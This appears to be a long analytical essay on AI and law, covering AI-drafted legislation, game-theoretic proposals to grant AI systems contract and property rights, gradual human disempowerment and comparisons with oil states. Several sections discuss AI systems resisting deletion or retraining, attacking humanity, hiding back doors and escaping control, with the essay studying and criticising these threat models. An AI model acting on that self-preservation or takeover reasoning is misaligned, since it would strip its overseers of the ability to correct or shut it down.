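Law-following AI is much better at stopping a ruler who breaks the law than one who controls the legislature and can make his orders legal. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws on its own. Armed Nazis had surrounded the building, and the government had kept the Communist members out. An AI agent that obeyed whatever parliament passed would have obeyed Hitler from then on. Designers could tell agents to put the constitution above ordinary laws and to distrust sudden transfers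 of power, but an AI system would then have to judge whether a government is legitimate, and few people would want it to make that decision alone.

### AI as a user and maker of law

AI systems may also help change the law. Kolt argues that agents will use law to pursue their goals, as companies do. An agent doing market research might buy data under a contract and demand a refund if the seller failed to deliver. It could not sue in its own name, because AI systems are not legal persons. Some scholars want to give them contract and property rights.

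AI has already helped write law. A Brazilian city government used it to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. The US Department of Transportation reportedly wants to draft regulations with AI, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and write opinions. Anthropic credits "several Claude models" with co-writing Claude's constitution and says they often wrote first drafts. AI systems therefore helped write the rules that govern them, although Anthropic's staff chose to involve them and remained responsible for the result.

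This becomes more dangerous if people stop reviewing the drafts. An agent that trades cryptocurrency could help write lenient cryptocurrency rules. Most agents will probably run on a handful of models, so the same model might draft a statute, advise the judge who interprets it and run the agency that enforces it. Any bias in the model would then affect all three branches of government, which are supposed to check one another. The secret loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups* would be especially harmful in such a system.

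AI systems could also produce rules faster than people can learn them, or justify them with reasoning that people cannot follow. Kolt calls the resulting loss of human influence "legal disempowerment". Legislatures could reduce the danger by using different models for drafting and for review, and by giving people time to read a rule before it takes effect. These steps would slow the process, and governments in a hurry might be tempted to skip them.

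## Contract and property rights for AI systems

Law-following AI works only if designers build obedience to the law into a system. If they fail, the system has little reason to obey, because it cannot own property and gains nothing by obeying. Some writers therefore propose giving AI systems private-law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

### Law before values

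In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares deciding what kind of robots we want to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant asks whether she could earn a living there, what things cost and whether people would rob her. She cares much less about how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson thought his students and a group of experts had both missed this point. When he asked the students in 2009 what kind of robots they would want in the future, most wanted stupid, short-lived ones that would be easy to kill. The experts, at a workshop, accepted powerful machines but mostly agreed that the machines must have the right values.

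He argues that while machines are about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive trading partners that settle disputes by law. Once machines are far more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. People would have few skills to sell, but they could live comfortably on their savings if the machines respected property. He thinks the best hope for this is that the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people.

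Hanson adds in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that the machines must be well integrated into society and gain power gradually and lawfully. They would then have no more reason to exterminate humanity than people now have to exterminate retirees. The comparison understates the danger, since retirees can vote and have children who love them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also suggests, as a protection, contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to stay loyal to them. If courts enforced such contracts for long enough, breaking them would put every other contract in doubt.

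*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that shared values would in principle be far better than trade, because a person who gains a lot by trading with the rest of the world would gain much more if everyone else wanted above all to please her. That is true, but Hanson is arguing about what people can achieve. Courts have long experience of enforcing contracts, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a machine and all its successors will keep certain values.

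### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) formally models the conflict that Hanson wanted law to prevent. It considers AI systems that can anticipate what people will do and whose goals partly conflict with people's. The systems are too strong for people to control reliably, but weak enough that a fight could end badly for the systems. They need not be conscious, because the model concerns only their behavior.

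Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A system that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is worth more to the owner than one that shares 40 per cent, so the owner has a reason to delete or retrain the second. That system cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and the government will probably help the owner. Shutting the system down benefits the owner but exposes everyone to the danger of retaliation.

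In the model, people and AIs can each attack the other side or ignore it. People attack by deleting the AIs, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The table gives the paper's payoffs, with the AIs' payoff listed first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

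A side that attacks an unprepared opponent takes everything that survives the fight, worth 5,000. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both end up with 1,000 when peace would have given each 3,000. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma over slowing down, but the stakes here are much higher.

Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to delete them, and a court could hardly order anything worse.

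Salib and Goldstein assume the payoffs in their model. They acknowledge that the real situation might be easier, for example if each side preferred peace as long as the other kept it, and they use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. The model can therefore be used to test a remedy under difficult conditions, but not to estimate how likely a conflict is.

### Why protection from cruelty is not enough

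If AI systems can suffer, some philosophers would give them legal protections like those animals have. Suppose the law forbids owners to delete a system or change its goals without its consent, but lets them decide what it works on. Under this law, if the AI obeys while people exploit it, its payoff rises from 0 to 1,500 and people's payoff falls from 5,000 to 3,500.

The AIs would rather obey than fight, since fighting brings them only 1,000. People would rather exploit the AIs than leave them alone, since leaving them alone brings people only 3,000. Neither side attacks, but people would be in danger if they stopped exploiting the AIs, because the AIs could then gain 5,000 by attacking.

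The result also depends on the exact payoffs. This kind of protection only moves value from people to AIs. The AIs must get more than 1,000 or they will fight, and people must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting the AIs, so the value to be divided must be more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no amount of protection can end it.

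The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people could earn more by breaking it. People who expected the AIs to grow stronger would want to break it soon.

### Trade that repeats

Ordinary buying and selling can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. Without a court, the buyer does best to take the goods and not pay, and the seller does best to take the money and not deliver. Each expects the other to cheat, so they do not trade. If a court will enforce the contract, neither gains by cheating, so they trade, which leaves the seller better off by 2 and the buyer by 3.

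Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts with people. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. It would also need property rights, or its owner could take the payment. And it would need the right to sue for harm, or people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have all three rights.

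Courts couldn't enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court in place. But courts can enforce small contracts between them, and the prospect of more trades gives both sides a reason not to attack. For example, if each trade brings each side 3 units of value, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

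This calculation is flawed because it treats 5,000 as the attacker's total gain, whenever the attack comes. The paper's appendix gives a shorter example with three trades worth 4 each and a surprise attack worth 10 in total. Peace is better in this example because three trades bring 12. But this assumes that an AI that attacks in the third round loses the 8 it has already earned, and it is hard to see why. If it had bought computers with the money, it would probably still have them. An AI that kept its earnings would finish with 18 by attacking in the last round, and people who foresaw this would attack first. Salib and Goldstein do say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

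### How patient both sides must be

A better test compares the gain from an attack with the value of future trade alone. This value depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is what 1 unit due at the next trade is worth now. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 3 at the next trade is worth 2.7 today and the one after that is worth 2.43. An endless series of trades is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

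With the main payoffs and a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Peace is better than a surprise attack if this is more than 5,000, which requires δ to be above 0.9994. With the appendix's payoffs, 4 / (1 − δ) must be more than 10, so δ only has to be above 0.6. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the model and suggest that it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With the main payoffs, that is true only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, even an endless series of trades is worth just 3,000, so an attack is better.

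A threshold of 0.9994 sounds extreme, but how extreme it is depends on how often the two sides trade.

| Time between trades | Least that $1 due in a year must be worth today |
|---|---|
| A year | 99.94 cents |
| A week | 96.9 cents |
| A day | 80 cents |
| An hour | Half a cent |

Almost any AI would be patient enough if it traded hourly, but almost none would be if it traded yearly. This assumes that each trade is worth the same however often trades take place.

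Fear of losing its rights has the same effect on an AI as impatience. Even if an AI does not mind waiting and trades daily, peace is the better choice only if the chance that people will repeal its rights and leave it with nothing is below about 20 per cent a year. The AI must also expect to survive long enough to make 1,667 daily trades. That takes more than four and a half years, but OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. An AI would have little reason to plan so far ahead unless a right to sue protected it from deletion or its successors shared its goals.

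War can break out even when peace is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack as well. For an AI to choose peace, it must be 99.9 per cent sure that people will do the same if peace is worth 5,001, but only 17 per cent sure if peace is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights early, as soon as AIs can use them sensibly. People could still exploit weak AIs at little risk, so giving up some of that profit would show that people meant to cooperate.

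Research on human conflicts gives the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims also have less religious violence today. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

Fear of a rival that is growing stronger can outweigh the gains from trade. The paper describes a hypothetical war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AIs' chance of winning will later rise to 95 per cent, they could then expect 76 per cent from a war and people only 4. Peace would still be possible, but people might get as little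 as 4 per cent, so they would be tempted to attack now, while they could expect 40. Salib and Goldstein are right that growth can solve this problem, but in the worst case trade would have to make the economy ten times larger to remove the temptation.

### Property as a shared interest

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs continuing to gain from trade with people. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs with property would protect human property in order to protect their own. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth of roughly $1 trillion the other 49 states could seize. They could amend the Constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards, though Americans also care about Alaskans. AIs that owned property could reason in the same way, even if people no longer did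 any useful work and lived entirely on their investments.

An earlier essay, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, argues that when a majority robs a minority, its members are left in a smaller group that has shown it will rob minorities, and any of them could be next. Suppose people own 10 per cent of all wealth and a large number of equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the people's share, each becomes 11 per cent richer, but each loses on balance if the precedent creates more than a 10 per cent chance that the others will later take everything it has. If people owned only 1 per cent, a risk of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs. On this argument people are safest when they own little, which conflicts with the goal of giving them a large share of the gains.

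Robbing a minority can hurt others too. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders could not recover their money from imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. Despite the damage to trade, the Inquisition lasted almost three centuries.

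Assadi discusses a harder case, the American government's removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s. He points out that the removal made other tribes distrust American promises and worsened later wars. But the white settlers' property remained secure. A majority can apparently rob a minority without endangering itself if everyone can see a clear line between the two groups.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns of such a line between people and AIs, because the robbers could believe that the robbery would happen only once. It recommends many kinds of machines and human-machine mixtures, all under the same law. Assadi adds that denying rights to every AI would itself draw the line.

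### When AIs have no reason to trade or hold back

Trade will end if people have nothing that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that does everything better than people may hire them for work that would otherwise use up its scarce chips. They concede that this argument fails if the scarce resource is one that people also need. An AI short of energy would do best to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". People would then have to rely on the kind of protection that Hanson and Assadi describe.

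That protection requires many AIs that fear one another, and a single AI stronger than everyone else combined would have nobody to fear. Assadi puts the chance of AI improving itself explosively on fixed hardware at only 5 to 10 per cent, because past progress has depended on ever more chips and data. He wrote before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic, so the estimate may be too low. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would be useless against an AI that could win a war without losing anything. They write that if the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful, we will die whether or not we grant them rights.

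Many separate AIs could also agree to respect one another's property and take everyone else's. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties often fail to reach agreements, because they cannot verify each other's strength or bind their future selves. Exchanging copies of their code might not help much, since a neural network is opaque even to the AI that runs on it. The AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He also argues that a better-organised group need not steal from others, just as Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach.

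The ice cream seller is safe partly because Amazon does not control the police. If AI systems took over most police and court work, people would have less protection than he has. AIs may also cooperate more easily than Assadi expects, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face break-in.

Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest treating copies as one decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. That is reasonable for their game, which has only two players. But it further weakens Assadi's argument, because a million copies of one model would have no reason to fear being robbed by each other.

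Courts would also need to know which copy of an AI holds which property and debts. Suppose an AI borrows $1 million, makes a thousand copies of itself and deletes the original. A judge would have to decide whether one copy owes the debt, all of them do or none does. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely. A public register like the one Hadfield proposes for AI agents could attach the debt to a registered identity that all the copies share.

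### Wealth and lawful power

An AI that spent nothing and doubled its money every year would turn $1 million into more than $1 trillion in twenty years. It could then buy chips, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict between AIs and people would come almost at once, so granting rights could at worst delay it. They admit that the delay could make the conflict much worse if the AI used its earnings to grow until it no longer feared or needed people.

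To prevent this, the proposal would make the rights conditional. An AI would lose them if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, or bought weapons or political influence. It would have no general right to privacy and would have to report how it used its computing power. Since a violation might cause no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much it helped the AI escape control. An AI can be fined only if it has money to lose, so granting it these rights also makes it easier to regulate.

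Salib and Goldstein would also ensure that AIs stood to lose a lot by attacking humans. An emergency shutdown system might deter an AI even if it worked only some of the time. So might a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs overthrew humanity.

The claim that rights can at worst delay a conflict holds only if AIs without rights would attack. If developers could keep their systems under control or give them compatible goals, rights would add danger and bring little benefit. Conditions on those rights would also be hard to enforce, since an AI barred from lobbying politicians could pay people to do it.

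AIs might not need to break the law to harm people. In a comment under *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader points out that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings. This is also a weakness in Hanson's position, because respect for the law protects people only as long as those who can change the law want to protect them.

### Whether companies would build such systems

A company that spends $1 billion training an AI expects to keep what the AI earns. Assadi argues that if AIs owned their wages, companies would have to train AIs that wanted to pay back their training costs. Only a well-aligned AI would do so voluntarily, so companies would have a commercial reason to solve alignment.

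Suppose the AI will earn $3 billion and promises to pay the company $1.2 billion. The company makes a profit on average only if the AI is more than 83 per cent likely to keep its promise, so it would have good reason to find out how trustworthy the AI was before paying to train it. But a rival in a country without AI rights would keep the whole $3 billion. Unless other countries passed the same law, developers would want to move.

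A company could also train its AI to want to give the company all its money. Much like AI systems today, the AI would then own nothing and have nothing to lose by rebelling. Lawmakers could require the AI to keep a minimum share, but it is hard to say what counts as a voluntary payment when the company designs what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein do not expect companies to give up ownership of their systems unless the law makes them.

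### Where legislatures stand

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from legal personhood for AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that a manufacturer could then tell an injured person to collect damages from a machine that owned nothing. The Parliament changed course in 2020 and declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

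Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but none has to and all should refrain for now. He sees no commercial need for legal personhood, because American law already binds people to contracts made by software they use. Private-law rights would partly address his worry that AI systems own nothing, since an AI that earned wages could pay some compensation for harm it caused. But an AI with $1 million could not pay for a $10 billion disaster, so its developer would have to remain liable as well.

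Chesterman lists several options, including a law reserving legal personality for people and their organisations. Several American states have already passed laws denying it to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so AI was not lawmakers' only concern. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, concentrated on AI. It proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and to bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

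These bans keep responsibility with people, which is useful while AI systems have no money of their own. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that knew about the bans would have less reason to expect cooperation. Contract and property law in the United States is mostly state law, so even if one state recognised an AI's bank account, a court in Idaho might not.

Legislatures may find it harder to take back AI rights than to repeal a ban. Chesterman observes that the category of legal persons rarely shrinks. Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly unite to withdraw AI rights after a serious attack, but by then AIs might hold contracts with millions of people who would lose money if the rights disappeared. A legislature that wanted to test such rights could start with a trust, in which a human trustee holds a small, capped share of an AI's earnings and spends it as the AI instructs.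 The trustee would legally own the money, so the AI would not have to become a legal person, and the legislature could end the scheme without taking away any rights.

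## Income and political power after human labour loses value

People who live on wages may find that nobody needs their work, whether AI systems own property or remain the property of companies. They would lose their wages, and perhaps also the influence they have because employers and governments depend on them. So far AI has replaced little human labour, and most working-age households still live on wages. The evidence about what might follow therefore comes mainly from economic theory and from countries that depend on oil revenue.

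### From lost wages to lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. People control these systems partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But companies and governments also serve people because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could end that need step by step:

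1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. Companies that keep employing people lose business, so even reluctant employers switch.
2. Wages shrink as a share of national income. People have less to spend, so companies produce less for them and more for one another and for AI systems.
3. The state collects less tax from wages and more from AI profits.
4. AI takes over the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the government no longer needs people to carry out its orders.
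5. Rulers who need neither their citizens' taxes nor their cooperation have little reason to heed them.

None of these steps requires an AI system that wants power or a politician who plans a coup. The usual remedy for lost wages is to tax those who gain and compensate those who lose. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxes on AI can only be a stopgap, because this remedy relies entirely on the state. People would depend on the state for their income just when it had less reason to serve their interests.

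*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment, for example, might lead voters to stop the change halfway. They could do so only if the government still responded to them, so much depends on whether mass unemployment comes before voters lose their influence.

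### When people can still earn a living

The first two steps are less certain than they look, because comparative advantage means people can find work even if AI is better at everything. It pays to hire a worse worker if that frees a better one for more valuable work.

Suppose an AI can use an hour on a server to do research worth $500 or to write five routine reports. Chips are scarce, so it can't do both. Each report costs $100 in lost research, so an employer would pay a person up to $100 to write one. If that person needs five hours, they can earn up to $20 an hour. The table shows how this maximum wage changes with the value of the research and with what is scarce. All the numbers are invented.

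| Situation | Cost of a report by AI | Most a person can earn in 8 hours | Daily cost of food, heating and rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce, research is worth $500 an hour | $100 | $160 | $60 |
| Chips are scarce, research is worth $5,000 an hour | $1,000 | $1,600 | $60 |
| Chips are plentiful, an hour on a server costs 50 cents | 10 cents | 16 cents | $60 |
| Land and energy are scarce too | $100 | $160 | $600 |

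The second row illustrates a surprising point from Goldstein and Salib, that people's wages can rise as AI gets better because the AI's time becomes more valuable. In the third row, the AI has time to spare and the wage collapses. AI would probably make many goods cheaper then, but a person earning 16 cents a day would need them to be almost free.

The wage in the last row is as high as in the first, but she can no longer live on it. Data centres and power stations need the same land and energy that people need for food and housing. If AI companies can pay more for them, prices rise beyond what she earns. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this competition, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge the danger. Higher land prices would benefit landowners but not tenants.

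Wages could also rise if people keep preferring human carers or musicians and spend more on them as they get richer. They could fall if AIs run out of valuable things to do, or if explaining a task to a person costs more than having an AI do it. Goldstein and Salib conclude that economists need better models before anyone can say that human labour will become worthless. That is fair, but the lack of good models is equally a reason not to count on high wages.

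Even good wages of this kind would give workers little bargaining power. An employer who pays $100 for a report could get one from an AI at the same cost, so a strike by report writers would hardly hurt the employer. British mill workers had more bargaining power because they could stop the mill by striking. Comparative advantage might therefore protect people's income without preserving the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose.

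### AI profits and oil revenue

A rentier state is funded by resource income rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987), the classic account, defines it as a state whose economy relies mainly on rent, or income from owning a resource, that comes from abroad. Few people help to produce this rent, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue but employed no more than 3 per cent of the labour force. Citizens paid virtually no taxes and, Beblawi thought, demanded less say in politics as a result. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to have a similarly weak reason to represent its citizens.

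Goldstein and Salib think this underestimates democracy. Voters do not want to starve, so if AI displaced most workers, a majority would want redistribution. Redistribution would also keep people important as customers. If the state gave them half of all income, companies would still have good reason to make what people want to buy, whether humans or AI did the work.

They also argue that AI profits are not like oil rents. Beblawi wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient" to make a rentier economy. A Gulf government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners, so it needs no taxpayers. A government that taxed privately owned AI would need the owners to pay. If they refused, or threatened to shut down production, the government would lose revenue, much as it does today when workers strike.

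This reading of Beblawi's definition is correct, but his reason for the definition is less reassuring. He explains that an internal rent cannot last without a vigorous productive sector at home, and he assumed that such a sector would include a large productive class. In an automated economy, the sector might consist of data centres and a small number of owners. Some of the income would also be external. An American company that sold AI services worldwide would earn much of its profit abroad, and the US government could tax that profit.

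The comparison with a strike is also weak because owners who can withhold revenue have power over the government that other citizens do not share. And a government could seize a data centre and keep it running, especially if AI systems did the engineering, which it cannot do with a striking engineer's skill.

### Who owns the AI

Goldstein and Salib criticize *Gradual Disempowerment* for its limited discussion of ownership, and their criticism has some merit. They list four possibilities but do not develop them in detail.

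If the government owned one dominant AI, the country would most resemble a Gulf state. The government would receive revenue without needing taxpayers' consent, and only elections and courts would make it share that revenue.

A few companies might instead offer similar AIs and compete fiercely, which would push prices close to costs. Customers would then gain more than shareholders, and there would be less profit to tax. If competition were weak, a few owners would supply much of the state's revenue, and the government would have reason to listen to them first. Beblawi observed that people who control the rent can use it to seize political power, unless politicians take the rent from them.

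Goldstein and Salib see the second possibility as a safeguard. They argue that even if one private company owned all AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. But the government would then own the dominant AI, the arrangement most like a Gulf state. They also mention taxing or regulating the company heavily, which would leave the government dependent on the company.

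A third possibility is that many cheap models can do most of the valuable work, so many people own them. The state would then depend on millions of taxpayers, as it does now. However, a model that anyone can get cheaply earns its owner little. The profits might instead go to the owners of the chips, power stations or land, who could be few.

Finally, billions of AI agents might own themselves and sell their labour, and the state would depend on the taxes they paid. Beblawi traces the history of democracy to the demand for no taxation without representation, which the AIs would then be entitled to make. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the AIs' total share of the vote, but the government would then favour people who do not fund it over the AIs that do.

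Ownership of AI companies also depends on policy. If people receive generous payments and the companies sell shares, some recipients will buy them, so early redistribution could broaden ownership later.

### Favours for a few or services for all

Goldstein and Salib's confidence in voters draws on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two co-authors set out in 2003. The theory assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. A dictator may need a few generals, while an elected leader needs about half the voters. If the selectorate is much larger than the coalition, the leader can easily replace his supporters, so they accept less in return for their support.

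A leader can reward supporters with private favours, such as cash or contracts, or with public goods, such as clean air, which everybody enjoys. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults and its leader has $1 million to spend. He can divide the money among his supporters or build a public health system worth $3,000 to every adult. The table shows what each supporter gets. In the last column, taxes on work fund the government. Healthier people earn more, so each adult pays $800 more in tax, and the leader gives this extra $800,000 to his supporters. The $3,000 is the health system's value to each adult after paying the extra tax.

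| Supporters the leader needs | Cash only | Health system, revenue from AI | Health system, revenue from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $3,000 | $83,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| 501 | $1,996 | $3,000 | $4,597 |

A leader who needs only ten supporters pays them in cash, and one who needs 501 builds the health system, wherever the money comes from. The second case illustrates Goldstein and Salib's argument that a leader will spend on the public as long as he must win elections. The middle row supports Kulveit and colleagues, because a leader who needs 100 supporters builds the health system only if his income comes from his citizens' work.

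Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, state the trade-off more generally. A leader with *W* supporters who provides an amount *g* of public goods at a price *p*, and gives each supporter an amount *z* of private goods, spends

*pg* + *Wz*.

The number of supporters therefore acts like the price of private goods. In their model, a person values *g* public goods and *z* private goods at √*g* + √*z*. With a fixed budget, supporters are best off when the leader spends a share *W* / (*W* + *p*) of it on public goods, where *W* is the number of supporters and *p* is the price of public goods. If *p* is 100, this share is 9 per cent for a leader with 10 supporters and 99 per cent for one with 10,000.

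The theory gives less reason to expect that a leader will keep needing so many supporters. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, democratic leaders keep their jobs only about half as long as autocrats, so they would often gain by needing fewer supporters. Obedient AI systems in the police and army would make it easier to rule with fewer, and the vote works as a commitment device only while nobody can take it away.

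Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also studied how governments respond to the threat of revolution. Governments whose income required little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid, tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Public goods here include freedom of assembly and of information, which help opponents organise. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and to democratise. This result counts against Goldstein and Salib's use of the theory, and they do not discuss it.

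Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method used in the original 2003 work on selectorate theory omits a relevant variable and so biases the results. The trade-off in the table does not depend on those results, but any claim about how strongly coalition size affects real governments does.

### Norway, the Gulf and the dispute over oil

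The Gulf states show that people can have an income without much power. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had hardly any relation to market value, according to Beblawi. Kuwait and its neighbours later offered their citizens free or very cheap health care and education, and most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes such deals across the Arab world as "authoritarian bargains", in which people receive welfare, jobs and security and stay out of politics. *Political Dominance*, from the Cairo human rights institute CIHRS, adds that the richer Gulf states have less to fear from rebellion because they distribute so much. States with smaller rents spend them mainly on their security forces.

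These bargains have lasted. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla now calls the Gulf economies "post-rentier", but the Belfer Center (2026) considers a productive economy in the region "a distant dream" and warns against underestimating the region's ability to survive as it is. The Gulf therefore fits the prediction that redistribution could prevent starvation and still leave people unrepresented. But most of these monarchies had never been democracies, so their people had no democratic vote to lose when oil wealth arrived.

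Norway was a democracy before it had oil. Its state controls much of the oil wealth, yet the government still answers to voters. Goldstein and Salib attribute this to elections and to the state's reliance on private companies to extract the oil. Venezuela was also a democracy when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976, but elected leaders dismantled that democracy after 1999. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers have looked for one across many more.

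Most studies found that oil makes an authoritarian country less likely to become democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as their history or culture. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil wealth harmed democracy.

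Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data as Haber and Menaldo and reached a different conclusion. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when only countries with more than $500 worth of oil and gas per person counted as producers. Haber and Menaldo had also concluded that resources did no harm because most of the 53 resource-dependent countries they looked at had become somewhat more democratic. Andersen and Ross object that countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy.

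Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then gained them by nationalising the industry or renegotiating the contracts. The effect is hard to see in the long data series because it combines 175 years in which governments mostly did not receive the profits with about 30 years in which they did.

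This account is more convincing, and it partly supports Goldstein and Salib. Oil seems to have become a problem when the state took over the profits, which is a good reason to keep AI in private hands and tax it. But the companies that previously held the profits were mostly foreign, so this history is not evidence that domestic owners would keep a government honest. The findings also concern autocracies that failed to become democracies. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, which does not mean that it destroys democracies.

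The evidence from oil states is mildly encouraging for a country that is already democratic. But every oil state still needs people to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, even if many of them are foreigners. A fully automated state would not need these workers, and no country has yet tried full automation.

### Taxes, funds and shares

Suppose AI companies make $10 trillion a year in profit in a country of 250 million adults, and voters want a quarter of it divided equally among all adults. A 25 per cent tax on the profits would provide $10,000 a year for each adult. If the companies paid out all their profits, a public wealth fund that owned a quarter of their shares would provide the same amount, as would giving those shares directly to citizens. The three options differ in who could stop the payments and whom the government would depend on.

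| | Tax on AI profits | Public wealth fund | Shares held by citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per adult | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Who could end it | The legislature, or owners who move abroad | The government | Company boards, or citizens who sell |
| Whom the state needs | The owners of AI | Hardly anyone, if it can spend the fund's income | Many small owners, if it taxes their dividends |

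A tax is the easiest option to introduce and adjust, and it keeps the government dependent on private owners. But owners can move profits to a country with lower taxes, and each new legislature can cut the payments.

A public fund does not have to pursue companies' profits, because it already owns the shares. But it also brings the state closest to Beblawi's description, since the government receives the income directly and decides who gets it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's highest court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaskans could vote him out, but citizens of a less democratic state would not have that remedy, so a fund needs strong legal limits on who can spend its money.

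Shares in each citizen's own name offer the most protection against the government, which would have to confiscate them openly from millions of people. But citizens can sell them. Kuwait's government used to reserve shares in new companies for every citizen, and Beblawi describes an active trade in which people sold these rights together with their citizenship certificates. A law could forbid sales for a period, or allow people to sell a year's dividends but not the share itself. Shares might also carry votes on how a company uses its AI, though founders often hold shares with extra votes, and millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together.

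A country without its own AI companies would have few domestic AI profits to tax, but it could tax the use of AI, including services bought from abroad. *Position* (2026) proposes such a "token tax", named after the fragments of text that models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense because workers who can still strike have more influence than people who live on transfers. A later government could still repeal the tax, so it would be safer to use part of the revenue to buy shares for citizens while they have the power to insist on it.

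## Decisions during the transition that could become permanent

Buying AI shares for citizens early makes sense because the opportunity may pass. Many other choices can wait. If trustworthy superintelligent advisers are only a few years away, they will solve some problems better than people can now, so most of today's work on those problems would be wasted. But their advice would come too late for any choice that had already become permanent.

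### When a problem can wait

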